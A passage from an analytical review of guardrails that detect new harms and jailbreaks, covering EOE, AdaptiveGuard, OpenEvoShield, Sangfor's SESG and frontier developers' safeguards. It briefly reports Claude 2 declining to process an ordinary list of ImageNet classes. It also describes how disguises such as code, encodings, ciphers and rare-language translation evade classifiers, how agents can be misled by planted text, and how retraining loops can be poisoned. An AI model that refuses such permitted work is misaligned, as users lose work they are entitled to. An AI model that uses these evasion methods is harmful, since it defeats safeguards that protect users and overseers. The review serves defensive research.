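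This makes the test easier than rejecting a harm nobody foresaw. Someone at the school whose homework assistant has a guardrail against essay writing could have a language model write 1,000 requests for fake notes from parents, and the guardrail could learn to reject them. But that person must already have thought of fake notes, so the school could simply add them to its list of harm categories and train the guardrail to recognise them by name.

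The experiment therefore measures only how well a written description can replace a collection of real examples. This matters because a company may read about a new kind of fraud in the news, or add a rule to its usage policy, before it has a single example from its own users. Generated text would let it train a guardrail that day. The results suggest that this guardrail would perform noticeably worse than one trained on real examples, and that the gap would vary greatly between harms.

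The acceptance rates of 55.78% and 66.38% are probably too optimistic for harms that nobody has described. Ganguly and colleagues object to generated outliers because writing them requires foresight about future harms. This objection is weaker if outliers for one harm also help the classifier reject others, as Hendrycks and colleagues found with varied collections of images. But a test that gives the generator the right categories can't show whether this happens.

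The same knowledge makes the comparison with score-based detectors harder to interpret. Abbas and colleagues tested their method on nine pairings of known and unknown data and report that it outperformed the baselines by a significant margin. A threshold on softmax probability or energy uses only what the classifier has learned from known data, while the rejection class also uses a description of the unknowns. Some of its advantage therefore comes from that extra information, and the comparison can't show how much comes from having a rejection class.

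A fairer experiment would show the generator only the known category and ask it to propose other harms. Researchers could then write outliers for those harms, train the rejection class on them and test it on categories that the generator was never given. They should also record which test categories the generator happened to propose, and report results for the rest separately.

Even this test might be too easy. Harm categories appear in published datasets and company policies, so a language model has probably read about most of them. If asked for harms other than unethical behavior, it would probably mention hate speech and drugs. A harder test would use kinds of misuse that first appeared after the generator's training data were collected.

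### Imagined classes for photographs

An experiment with photographs comes closer to this fairer test. In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose unknown classes when given only the names of the known ones. They also measured how the detector performs when given the true names of the unknown classes, so we can estimate how much knowing them in advance would help.

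Their method, EOE, uses CLIP instead of training a rejection class. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures with accompanying text to represent images and words in a shared feature space. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a horse" and choosing the most similar one. EOE adds the imagined classes to the list of phrases.

For each known class in a near-unknown test, Cao and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 for three similar-looking categories, such as zebra, giraffe and deer for "horse". EOE then measures the cosine similarity s_i(x) between photograph x and each of the K known and L imagined labels, and a softmax over all K + L labels turns the similarities into probabilities p_i(x).

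The final score rewards a match with a known label and penalises a match with an imagined one:

S(x) = max over known labels of p_i(x) − β × max over imagined labels of p_k(x)

A low score means that the photograph is probably unknown. The main experiments set β to 0.25.

Suppose a photograph of a zebra gets a probability of 0.30 for "horse", 0.60 for the imagined label "zebra" and 0.10 for the other known labels combined. Its score is 0.30 − 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. Without the imagined label, the known labels would share all the probability, and "horse" would get 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The imagined label takes probability away from the known labels, as a rejection class does.

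EOE can reject inputs from an unknown class even when the language model hasn't guessed that class. In one test, the known set contained ten types of object and the unknowns included steam locomotives. EOE rejected the locomotives because it matched them to "submarine", a class GPT-3.5 had proposed. In another test, it rejected antelopes because they resembled the imagined class "giraffe". Cao and colleagues don't expect their generator to guess the true unknown classes very often.

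The table gives the rates at which inputs from unknown classes were accepted. The first row averages two tests on everyday objects and animals, in which the unknown classes resemble the known ones. In the next four rows, half of the classes in a specialised collection were known and the rest unknown. MaxLogit scores an input by its highest similarity to a known label, without applying softmax.

| Test | Softmax, known labels | MaxLogit, known labels | Imagined labels added | True unknown labels added |
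|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals | 11.2% | 11.9% | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| Bird species | 83.6% | 76.9% | 74.7% | 61.2% |
| Car models | 84.0% | 72.2% | 76.8% | 58.3% |
| Dishes | 43.4% | 41.7% | 38.0% | 11.3% |
| Pet breeds | 63.9% | 65.7% | 52.6% | 29.2% |
| Average of the four specialised tests | 68.7% | 64.1% | 60.5% | 40.0% |

The imagined labels helped only modestly. On the specialised tests, they lowered the average rate by 3.6 points compared with MaxLogit, the better of the two scores that use only known labels. On car models, MaxLogit did better than EOE. The average advantage is much smaller than one might expect from Abbas and colleagues' comparison with score-based detectors. One likely reason is that GPT-3.5 had no description of the unknowns.

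Adding the true names made a far larger difference. It almost eliminated the errors on everyday objects and lowered the average error on the specialised tests by a further 20.5 points. Only the list of names changed, so the improvement shows how much knowing the true names in advance helped in these experiments.

The earlier split into overlap and loss from imperfect outliers doesn't correspond exactly to the 40.0 and 20.5 points here. The detector with true labels still has only names to work with, so it resembles a classifier trained on text that Llama 3 wrote from a description. Nothing in the table corresponds to training on real outliers. The 20.5 points measure the loss from not having the right description, which is separate from the generation loss in the harmful-text experiment, where a description replaced real examples. A guardrail that faced an unforeseen harm would presumably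 suffer both losses.

The remaining errors also depend on the model. An experienced birdwatcher can tell apart many of the bird species that CLIP confuses. Similarly, some of the overlap between harm categories may come from the limits of a classifier built on Llama-2 13B, and a stronger model might reduce it.

### What a language model fails to imagine

The tests with far unknowns show how a generator's tendencies can limit coverage. Cao and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known set. They asked GPT-3.5 to summarise the classes into broad categories and then name things that look similar but are unrelated. The list is mostly landscapes, weather and flowers, such as "Waterfall", "Sunflower field" and "Starry night sky". Many entries appear several times in the same or nearly the same words.

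| Unknown photographs | Known labels only | Imagined labels added | True unknown labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 30.9% | 12.3% | Not tested |
| Scenes, first collection | 37.6% | 20.4% | Not tested |
| Scenes, second collection | 44.7% | 30.2% | 13.2% |
| Textures | 57.9% | 57.5% | 24.3% |

EOE became much better at rejecting plants and scenes, which the list covered well, but barely improved on textures, which the list almost entirely omitted. CLIP could recognise many of the textures when given their names, so the failure was mainly due to the language model not proposing them. A guardrail's developers could have the same problem if a language model proposed dozens of variations on fraud but left out some quite different harm, and they couldn't detect the gap by counting the outliers.

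Cao and colleagues also varied the instructions, asking for classes that look similar to the known ones, classes that look different, or classes that are unrelated. For "horse", the second and third versions produced suggestions such as pineapple and laptop. The unknown acceptance rate, averaged over textures, a set of near unknowns and the dishes, was 60.2% with no imagined classes, 56.4% with similar classes, 58.0% with different ones and 60.6% with unrelated ones. Outliers therefore helped only when chosen with some care, and the best instruction lowered the rate by less than four points.

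Changing the language model mattered even less. On the same three tests, five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral produced averages between 54.2% and 56.4%, with GPT-4 doing best and GPT-3.5 worst. These differences were small compared with the benefit of knowing the true names. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones might propose more varied classes, but those classes would still be guesses about which unknowns will arrive.

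Model refusals could be a more serious obstacle for harmful text than for photographs. Cao and colleagues found that Claude 2 declined to process the full list of ImageNet classes because of its safety precautions. A model that refuses a list of ordinary objects might well refuse to write examples of abuse. If it refused only the worst examples, the training set would contain mild versions of each harm but not severe ones.

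Imagined classes can also be too close to the known ones. EOE removes any suggestion whose name exactly matches a known class. In one near-unknown test, it also had to remove names more than 85% similar to a known name, because they would have made it reject too many known photographs. Guardrail developers would need a similar check, but it would be harder to define for harms, because two descriptions of the same kind of misuse can use different words, and an acceptable request can be worded much like a harmful one.

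Later image methods address this problem of distance in different ways. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes ODPC, which has a language model use the meanings of the known labels to construct "peer classes" outside the known set. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports that a model shown photographs of known classes proposes outliers very similar to them, which worked for near unknowns but failed for far ones. For far unknowns, its method, MM-OOD, therefore suggests outlier classes from text alone, generates pictures of them, and then uses those pictures to suggest more.

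Separate procedures for near and far unknowns also require someone to predict which kind will appear. EOE has three prompts, one each for far unknowns, near unknowns and unseen members of a specialised group such as birds. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes knowledge of the task, and they tested EOE with the far prompt for everything. It still beat the softmax score, which uses no imagined classes, on four of the six near and specialised tests. On pet breeds, however, its unknown acceptance rate rose from 52.6% to 67.3%, worse than the 63.9% for softmax.

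## AdaptiveGuard: treating new jailbreaks as outliers

Developers can train a guardrail on attacks that people have already used, instead of imagining unknown ones. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a guardrail trained this way, which they developed with the toll-road operator Transurban. The company's Australian customers used to choose from menus in a virtual assistant with prewritten answers. The new assistant uses a language model, so customers can type anything, including a request for ways to avoid paying tolls.

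AdaptiveGuard flags prompts that look different from its ordinary training data and then retrains on them. It uses existing jailbreak prompts as training outliers instead of generating boundary outliers, so it is closer to the outlier exposure of Hendrycks and colleagues than to OWCP or VOS.

### Familiar requests in disguise

To show why a fixed guardrail isn't enough, Yang and colleagues tested LlamaGuard-8B, a guardrail from Meta, on 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts. They then disguised each prompt in three ways without changing what it asked for:

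| Form of the prompt | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Plain wording | 72% |
| Wrapped in a template of instructions | 50% |
| Embedded in computer code | 20% |
| Encoded as a string of characters | 12% |

Every row used the same underlying requests, so only their form can explain the drop. A missed prompt isn't necessarily a successful jailbreak, since the chatbot might refuse it or fail to decode it.

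### Two margins and two centres

AdaptiveGuard is built on GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, and has two outputs, safe and unsafe. It learned to tell them apart from 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts in Aegis, a public collection. Another 17,176 prompts, all jailbreaks, served as outliers. These don't contribute to the safe-or-unsafe loss. They enter only through a second loss, which acts on the energy E:

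L = average over ordinary prompts of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + average over jailbreaks of max(0, m_out − E(x))²

Ordinary prompts here include both safe and unsafe prompts written in plain language. The loss pushes their energy below the margin m_in and the energy of jailbreaks above the margin m_out. Suppose m_in is −8 and m_out is −4. An ordinary prompt with an energy of −6 adds 2² = 4 to the loss, and a jailbreak with an energy of −7 adds 3² = 9. An ordinary prompt at −9 and a jailbreak at −3 add nothing, because each is on the correct side of its margin.

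After training, AdaptiveGuard uses a different score to detect outliers. It averages the vectors for all parts of a prompt in the second-to-last layer, then measures the Mahalanobis distance from this average to the centre of the safe class and to the centre of the unsafe class. It flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold τ:

min(d_safe(x), d_unsafe(x)) > τ

The jailbreaks therefore help detection only by changing the features, as the outliers did in NPOS. In the tests, this distance gave a better F1 than energy, although the training loss acts directly on energy. This is possibly because energy depends on only two logits here, while the distance uses hundreds of features.

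A flagged prompt triggers a light form of retraining called LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The guardrail blocks a prompt only if its classifier labels it unsafe, so a new jailbreak that is flagged but labeled safe still reaches the chatbot. Flagging helps later, once the guardrail has learned from the prompt.

Using real jailbreaks avoids the risk that a generator will misrepresent them, but they aren't necessarily near the edge of the known classes. Many are long role-play scripts, whereas every ordinary training prompt has fewer than 100 characters. Like the random photographs in outlier exposure, they may be so easy to reject that the network doesn't learn a tight boundary from them.

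### Detecting and learning ten kinds of jailbreak

The detection test used 1,050 jailbreak prompts, 105 from each of ten families, and 954 ordinary prompts, of which 314 were safe and 640 unsafe. Setting τ at the 99th percentile of the training distances worked best of the three settings tried, with 95.5% recall and 96.8% precision. The paper also gives the number of jailbreaks caught as 992, which would be 94.5% recall, so one of these figures is presumably a mistake.

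Those figures imply that the detector flagged about 33 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. The threshold flags only 1% of the training prompts it was set on, so new ordinary prompts looked somewhat more like outliers than the training prompts did.

Precision also depends on how common jailbreaks are, and they made up more than half of this test. If they were 1% of real traffic and the error rates stayed the same, only about 22% of flagged prompts would be jailbreaks. Someone would have to remove the ordinary prompts before retraining, or the guardrail might learn to block legitimate requests. The adaptation experiment doesn't test this risk, because Yang and colleagues used only jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged.

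For each family, the researchers held out 50 of those jailbreaks for testing and retrained AdaptiveGuard on the others one at a time. It needed a median of two updates (range 2 to 38) to reach its best catch rate. LlamaGuard, retrained the same way, needed a median of four (range 4 to 44). Template attacks were among the quickest to learn, and encoded or translated prompts took longer. Prompts made from one template share most of their text, so two examples may be enough to recognise the rest. This is useful against a script that many people copy, but it doesn't show that the guardrail would recognise a rewritten version.

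After retraining, AdaptiveGuard kept a median F1 of 85 on the ordinary prompts, and its score varied by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. To judge that figure, it helps to consider a guardrail that calls every prompt unsafe. It would catch all the jailbreaks and, because two-thirds of the ordinary prompts are unsafe, would still have an F1 of 80.3 if "unsafe" is the positive class:

| Guardrail | Jailbreaks caught | F1 on ordinary prompts |
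|---|---|---|
| Calls every prompt unsafe | 100% | 80.3 |
| AdaptiveGuard, all parameters retrained | 100% | 80.0 |
| AdaptiveGuard, light retraining | 99% | 85.2 |

Retraining all the parameters may therefore have taught the model to call almost everything unsafe. Light retraining evidently avoided that, but it beat the trivial guardrail by only five points. LlamaGuard-8B scored 80 after its updates, though AdaptiveGuard had the advantage of training on prompts from the same collection.

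In a more realistic test, a single copy of AdaptiveGuard learned all ten families in sequence and caught every held-out jailbreak. Yang and colleagues conclude that it also continues to detect earlier attacks, but they seem to have tested each family just after the model learned it, which wouldn't show whether it could still detect that family after learning later ones.

### How new were the attacks?

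The training outliers come from *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of jailbreaks for testing models that accept both text and pictures. It includes jailbreaks that use persuasion techniques, veiled wording and strings of characters found by automated search. It also uses 78 templates that Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) gathered from the website Jailbreak Chat for *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*.

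Two of the test families can't count as unseen attacks. AIM, a role-play template, almost certainly appeared in training, because it comes from the same website and the published dataset, *JailBreakV 28K*, contains it. DAN, another role-play family, probably overlaps with the training data too, since the study of the 78 templates traces several versions of it.

The overlap doesn't explain the overall result, though. The detector missed at most 58 jailbreaks in total. Even if all 58 were among the 840 prompts from the other eight families, it would still have caught 93% of those prompts.

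Four families use ciphers, other encodings or translation into a rare language. These are the most likely to be unseen kinds of attack, because Luo and colleagues list no ciphers among their methods and deliberately left out multilingual attacks. By the same reasoning, the detector caught at least 86% of these 420 prompts, so it can flag disguises quite different from its training outliers.

It is less clear how much the training outliers contributed. Yang and colleagues compared four detection scores on the same trained model, but didn't test a version trained without outliers. An encoded prompt looks so unlike short English sentences that plain Mahalanobis distance might have flagged it even without them. At least 4,000 of AdaptiveGuard's 17,176 outliers must also be repeats, because the collection they come from has at most 13,000 different texts. Of its 28,000 entries, 20,000 come from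 pairing each of 5,000 texts with four pictures.

Length could be another shortcut. A detector trained on ordinary prompts of under 100 characters might flag a jailbreak partly because it is long, and might flag a customer's message for the same reason if it includes a toll invoice they want to dispute. One of the test families translates prompts into Zulu, so an ordinary question from a Zulu speaker might also be flagged because the language is unfamiliar. The test can't show how often this would happen because every outlier in it was harmful. A fairer test would apply the same changes to harmless requests.

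Success on these ten families doesn't guarantee success on others either. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a detector adapted to one labelled collection did well on some jailbreaks but much worse on certain unseen ones. A method that used no attack-specific labels did well on all of them.

All ten families are novel in form, but the experiment doesn't test novel content, because Yang and colleagues made every test jailbreak by disguising an unsafe prompt from Aegis. In the earlier school example, AdaptiveGuard might well flag a request for an essay disguised as computer code, but a short, plain request for a fake note from a parent would look much like the ordinary prompts it was trained on. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* argues that harmful content in ordinary wording may never trigger AdaptiveGuard's retraining. Sangfor's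 tests on production threats offer a partial check on this objection.

### Unfamiliar attacks on groups of agents

Detection was much less reliable in a test that included attacks resembling normal activity. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of AI agents that exchange messages while working on a shared task. An attacker who controls one agent, or plants text in a tool or shared memory, can mislead the others.

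OpenEvoShield represents each round of messages as a network of agents and looks for anomalies in single agents, small groups and the whole network. It updates its model of attacks ten times as fast as its model of normal behaviour, so that it can learn a new attack quickly without coming to accept it as normal. It uses an energy score to label activity "unknown" if the activity doesn't fit the known classes. Its training loss has the same two-margin form as AdaptiveGuard's, but the paper doesn't specify which outliers it used for this loss.

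The simulation ran for 100 rounds. Variants of known attacks appeared from round 31, and four categories withheld from training appeared in the last 30 rounds. OpenEvoShield detected 61.8% of the new attacks on average and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless agents. The best competing system, which also kept learning but could not label activity as unknown, detected 19.3%.

The detection rate was highest, at 71.5%, for attacks that flood the agents' shared memory, which leave distinctive traces over time. It was lowest, at 52.2%, for attacks carried over from a different kind of task. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate to these attacks' similarity to normal reasoning. This fits the image and traffic tests, where results were also poor for unknowns that resembled known classes.

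Without the energy score, AdaptiveGuard identified no attacks as new, but the share of attacks that succeeded in the final phase rose only from 15.8% to 22.5%. Other parts of the system evidently stopped many attacks.

The results warrant caution. The system learns from the true label of each round, which an operator facing a new attack wouldn't have. The checklist attached to the paper describes a different system, and the paper lists the two energy margins as 25 and −25, the reverse of what its formula requires. The reversal is presumably a misprint, because with those values the loss would be zero for every energy between them.

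Zhang and colleagues checked that each withheld attack was at least a fixed distance from every training example in feature space. They therefore excluded unseen attacks closer to the training data, which would be harder to detect. They also didn't test attackers who know how the detector works and adjust their messages to avoid it.

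## New threats in a production guardrail at Sangfor

AdaptiveGuard retrains only on prompts that its detector flags, so it might never learn from a harmful request in ordinary wording. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* tests this with threats that got past the production guardrail of Sangfor, a security company. Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated the guardrail mainly with a system called Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG).

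Previously, staff labelled examples of each new threat by hand and retrained the model, often several times. This took 40 to 90 hours per threat, and the team could handle three or four threats a month. SESG takes 16 to 24 hours, only about two of which need human work. These figures are measured from when someone finds the threat, so they exclude the time when the misuse went unnoticed.

### From a missed threat to a new version

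The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. It labels a request, or a request and its answer, as harmful or benign, names a harm category and gives a justification. It has no rejection class. Each round of updating has five steps:

1. Staff find a failure. They learn of new jailbreaks from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. New harm categories come to light mainly through customers, such as a bank that notices the guardrail letting through requests for help with gambling.
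2. Sangfor's blue team, its defensive security staff, confirms the threat. It describes the threat, including where acceptable requests end and harmful ones begin, and attaches at least 30 examples.
3. Three language models write about 4,000 samples, half harmful and half benign. Using several models adds variety and reduces the problem of one model refusing to write them.
4. SESG checks each label against the blue team's description, then has the current guardrail judge every sample eight times. It keeps all the samples that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easy ones. Between 50% and 70% of the samples remain.
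5. SESG trains a fresh copy of the base model on the data kept from every round so far. It deploys the result if F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. Otherwise it generates new data or adds a stage of reinforcement learning.

Retraining from scratch avoids a problem described in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), where updating an existing model for a new threat makes it worse at detecting older ones. The paper also warns that full retraining is expensive, but a model this small needs only about six hours on eight high-end graphics processors. After six rounds, the guardrail's F1 on six public safety benchmarks had changed by −0.2 to +3.0 points.

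### Boundary samples written after discovery

For a new jailbreak, SESG rewrites plain, already labeled requests in the new form. It rewrites harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so the guardrail can learn that the form alone isn't a sign of harm. AdaptiveGuard's tests didn't include harmless requests rewritten this way.

For a new harm category, the benign samples cover the same topic as the harmful ones. If the harmful samples ask how to bet, for example, a benign one might ask how to discourage gambling. At the school with the homework assistant, a harmful sample might ask for a fake note from a parent, and a benign one might ask what the school's absence policy requires. If the benign samples covered unrelated topics, the guardrail could do well in training by blocking every mention of gambling or absence notes.

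Like the outliers in OWCP and VOS, these samples lie near a boundary. But SESG generates them only after people have identified a harm and described its boundary, and it generates them on both sides. This makes coverage a much smaller problem for that harm, but the samples offer no protection until the harm has been found.

Each round also did little to prepare the guardrail for threats it didn't cover. F1 on gambling requests rose from 52.4 to 60.0 over three rounds on other threats, then to 98.6 after the round on gambling. F1 on requests disguised as mathematics rose from 58.0 to 68.7 over five rounds on other threats, then to 97.0 after the round on those requests.

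The original guardrail caught only 43% of the harmful gambling requests. On role-play jailbreaks, it caught 97% of the harmful requests but also blocked 67% of the benign ones. SESG therefore balances the easy samples it keeps according to whether the guardrail misses harmful requests or blocks benign ones.

Keeping only the difficult samples lowered F1 on gambling from 98.6 to 90.1. The paper reports a similar drop on role-play, to 89.4, but the error rates beside that figure imply an F1 of about 93.6, so the drop was probably smaller. Hendrycks and colleagues also found a drawback to concentrating on difficult outliers. Sangfor's researchers didn't test replacing the benign samples on the same topic with unrelated ones, so it is unclear how much the boundary samples contribute.

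### Where AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged nothing

The paper follows six threats. Three are jailbreaks with new forms, which rewrite requests in classical Chinese, wrap them in role-play or express them as equations. The other three are new categories of harmful content, namely gambling facilitation and two kinds of misinformation. The first kind is false claims about which country a place belongs to, such as a question about hot pot that assumes Chongqing is in South Korea. The second is dangerous safety advice, such as telling people to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak.

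The table gives F1 scores. SESG's are from the round that targeted each threat. The last column shows what a guardrail would score by calling every request harmful, which I calculated from the size of each test set:

| Threat | Novel in | Original guardrail | AdaptiveGuard | SESG | Everything called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | Form | 72.68 | 93.59 | 96.65 | 69.8 |
| Role-play | Form | 84.13 | 94.49 | 98.44 | 79.7 |
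| Mathematical disguise | Form | 57.95 | 92.52 | 97.00 | 62.4 |
| False territorial claims | Content | 21.56 | 18.80 | 98.98 | 69.4 |
| Dangerous safety advice | Content | 60.96 | 70.05 | 99.21 | 82.1 |
| Gambling facilitation | Content | 52.42 | 86.35 | 98.61 | 64.2 |

AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged nothing for either kind of misinformation, so the guardrail never learned these categories. AdaptiveGuard's score of 70.05 on safety advice doesn't mean that it partly detected the threat, because Sangfor's own guardrail scored between 70 and 71.3 on the same test after rounds that targeted other threats.

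On the other four threats, the detector flagged 20% to 60% of each batch SESG generated. Half of each batch was benign, so these percentages aren't detection rates for harmful requests. Sangfor's researchers then trained AdaptiveGuard on the full batches, so its scores on these threats are probably higher than if it had been trained only on the requests the detector flagged.

One of those four threats was gambling facilitation, which is new in content. A detector built for unusual forms can therefore detect some new content, perhaps because gambling has a distinctive vocabulary. However, a false claim about Chongqing uses the same words as a true one, so recognising it requires factual knowledge.

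The comparison confirms that harmful content in ordinary wording can escape AdaptiveGuard. But it doesn't show that SESG can detect such content automatically, because people had confirmed every threat before SESG learned it. AdaptiveGuard had to find the two kinds of misinformation by itself.

### One company's threats and tests

Sangfor's researchers helped build SESG, chose the six threats from 15 that arose between April and June 2026, and tested the system mostly on traffic from Sangfor's customers. They describe the harmful test cases as requests that the original guardrail had let through, and many of the benign ones as requests it had wrongly flagged. Choosing cases this way makes the original guardrail look worse than it would on ordinary traffic.

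Sangfor bases its harm categories on the content laws where the product operates, so other developers may never have meant their guardrails to block false territorial claims. None of the eight open guardrails compared scored above 27.1 on these claims. On safety advice and gambling, the best of them scored 88.8 and 84.2 without any special training, so those categories were less new to the field than to Sangfor.

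Some of the tests are small. The one for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful and 56 benign cases. SESG's F1 of 99.21 means that it missed two harmful cases and wrongly flagged no benign ones, but with so few benign cases, the true rate of wrong flags could be as high as about 5%.

SESG scored between 92.4 and 97.1 on three sets of jailbreaks that the researchers took or reproduced from other published work. Those sets contain no benign prompts, so a guardrail that blocked everything would score 100. The researchers also repeated all six rounds with three other base models, and each finished with an F1 above 95 on every threat, so the results evidently don't depend on one model. There is still no outside test for the new harm categories.

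### Looking for harms that nobody has named

SESG also has an automatic way to look for new harm categories. It converts each conversation x into a vector φ(x) using BGE-M3, a general-purpose text embedding model, and calculates a novelty score:

s(x) = (1/k) × sum over the k nearest training samples x′ of [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

This score is the average cosine distance between a conversation and its ten nearest training samples (k = 10). For example, an average cosine similarity of 0.6 gives a score of 0.4. A higher score means the conversation is less like the guardrail's training data.

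SESG scores each training sample against the others and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. It keeps live conversations that score above the threshold and clusters similar ones. The blue team reviews each cluster with at least 30 members and decides whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. After each update, SESG recalculates the threshold with the new training data so that a category it has learned no longer counts as novel.

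This score is similar to the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues, but it uses a separate embedding model, which may preserve differences in topic that the guardrail's own features discard. Its weakness is that harmful requests on a familiar topic will also look familiar. For example, the false claim about Chongqing appears in a question about hot pot.

The paper doesn't report how often this signal finds a category before customers do, or whether it found any of the three new categories in the table. It says such gaps are discovered mainly through customers. The 14 threats SESG learned are therefore evidence that its updates work, but not that its novelty score can find new harms.

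*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) uses a language model for the search instead. The researchers gave the model a list of known categories of illicit promotion and let it propose a new one when none fitted. After grouping the proposals, they found eight new categories, including usury and software piracy. Analysts still have to validate them, but each proposal comes with a name, whereas a high distance score comes with no explanation.

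### Ten thousand false flags per million requests

The threshold is set at the 99th percentile, so it flags about 1% of inputs that resemble the training data. If ordinary live requests resemble that data equally well, a million of them would produce about 10,000 false flags.

If 100 requests for a new kind of misuse arrive among that million and 60 of them exceed the threshold, only one flag in about 168 is genuine. An analyst who spent a minute on each flag would need about four working weeks to read them all.

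Clustering makes the work manageable because the 10,060 flagged conversations could form at most 335 clusters of 30 or more, and probably far fewer, since many false flags would have little in common. If the 60 genuine ones fell into one cluster, the blue team would see it. But if only 20 of the 100 exceeded the threshold, their cluster would be too small to be sent to the team. The rule therefore makes rare misuse harder to catch than common misuse, even if the rare kind is more dangerous. Waiting for more traffic would help, but the paper doesn't specify how long SESG keeps flagged conversations.

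The actual flag rate could easily exceed 1%. AdaptiveGuard's detector, set at the same percentile, flagged about 3.5% of new ordinary prompts, or 35,000 per million. Sangfor's training data also came mostly from its blue team and public benchmarks, so ordinary customer requests may differ considerably from it.

A 1% flag rate may be acceptable for a system that sends clusters to human reviewers, but it would be high for one that blocks requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's jailbreak filters, reports that an earlier version refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its usefulness in deployment. The newer version refuses 0.05%.

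Developers can tolerate more flags if the consequences are milder. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to an early Anthropic figure cited in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests flagged may differ.

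### Why people remain in the loop

SESG learned 14 of the 15 threats that arose in about its first two months. The exception was a jailbreak that used a language with little training data. SESG failed on it twice, then passed it to the blue team. The language models that write the samples are weak in such languages, so the samples were poor even though the threat was known exactly. A generator also limited a detector when GPT-3.5 failed to suggest textures as unknown classes.

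People also confirm every threat before an update begins. A fully automatic loop would be faster, and some evidence suggests it can work. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied jailbreaks and ordinary requests from ten months of 2023. The miss rate of a detector trained on the first month rose steadily from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels reduced its miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, and the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign requests.

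This works only if jailbreaks change gradually, because a detector that labels a completely new attack benign will then train on that error. Piet and colleagues added a separate monitor that takes the suspected jailbreak wording from a prompt, combines it with other questions known to be harmful and checks whether the chatbot answers them. The monitor found some new attacks that the retrained detector had missed, but it also raised more false alarms, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts. Because it relies on known harmful questions, it can detect new jailbreak wording but wouldn't recognise a new category of harm.

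Their study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who does know could try to poison the loop by getting misleading examples into its training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoning 1% of the training data in a similar loop could make a classifier block nearly all harmless requests of a chosen kind or miss most harmful ones. The paper also reports that Anthropic uses such a loop in its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections for its more capable models.

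Other security systems that learn from live traffic have the same weakness. *WAPP* (2026) filters out untrusted observations before a website firewall uses them to learn which traffic to allow.

At Sangfor, an attacker could send many similar requests to create a cluster of 30, but people on the blue team would still have to confirm that it is a real threat. The blue team also writes the description that SESG uses to generate samples and check their labels, so a few misleading requests can't directly determine what counts as harmful.

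The protection is incomplete because people confirm only the original evidence. Language models then write and check thousands of samples without further human review. Sangfor can discard a bad version and return to the previous one, but only if someone notices the problem. The paper says the human check makes the loop hard to poison, but it doesn't report an experiment testing this.

### What frontier developers describe

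Public descriptions from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mention no classifier output that means "unknown kind of harm". In Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), each classifier is designed to detect a specific type of harm. To find misuse that its existing systems might miss, Anthropic groups conversations by topic, looks for unusual account activity and monitors sources such as hacker forums. Sangfor similarly uses classifiers for known harms and has people investigate possible new ones.

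Anthropic describes a cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 with four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. This "safety margin" might stop an unfamiliar cyberattack request, but it wouldn't identify the request as a new kind of misuse. The classifier also covers only cybersecurity, which excludes, for example, fraud that involves no malware.

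Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, part of its Gemini documentation, describes the closest thing to an "unknown" output. The configurable filters cover four harm categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The codes for why a prompt was blocked include "OTHER", for all other reasons, and one for an unspecified reason. Google calls these catch-all codes and doesn't say that they detect new harms. In its note on "OTHER", Google mentions only that the service doesn't support every language.

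OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of protection for its model Astra. The model refuses harmful requests, classifiers screen for misuse, and further checks look for misuse afterwards. OpenAI also retests its defences against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and has a team on call at all hours to respond to new ones.

In Anthropic's published updates, as in Sangfor's, new training follows the discovery of a threat. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

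A later update at Anthropic instead made a classifier block less. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should catch. As at Sangfor, this written description of the boundary guided the new training data. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the classifier on that data reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%.

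A classifier that takes the written policy as input can work without new training data. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes such a model, which lets a developer add a rule for a new harm before collecting or generating any examples. The developer must still know about the harm to write the rule, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can perform better.

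## Two ways to flag new harms without generated outliers

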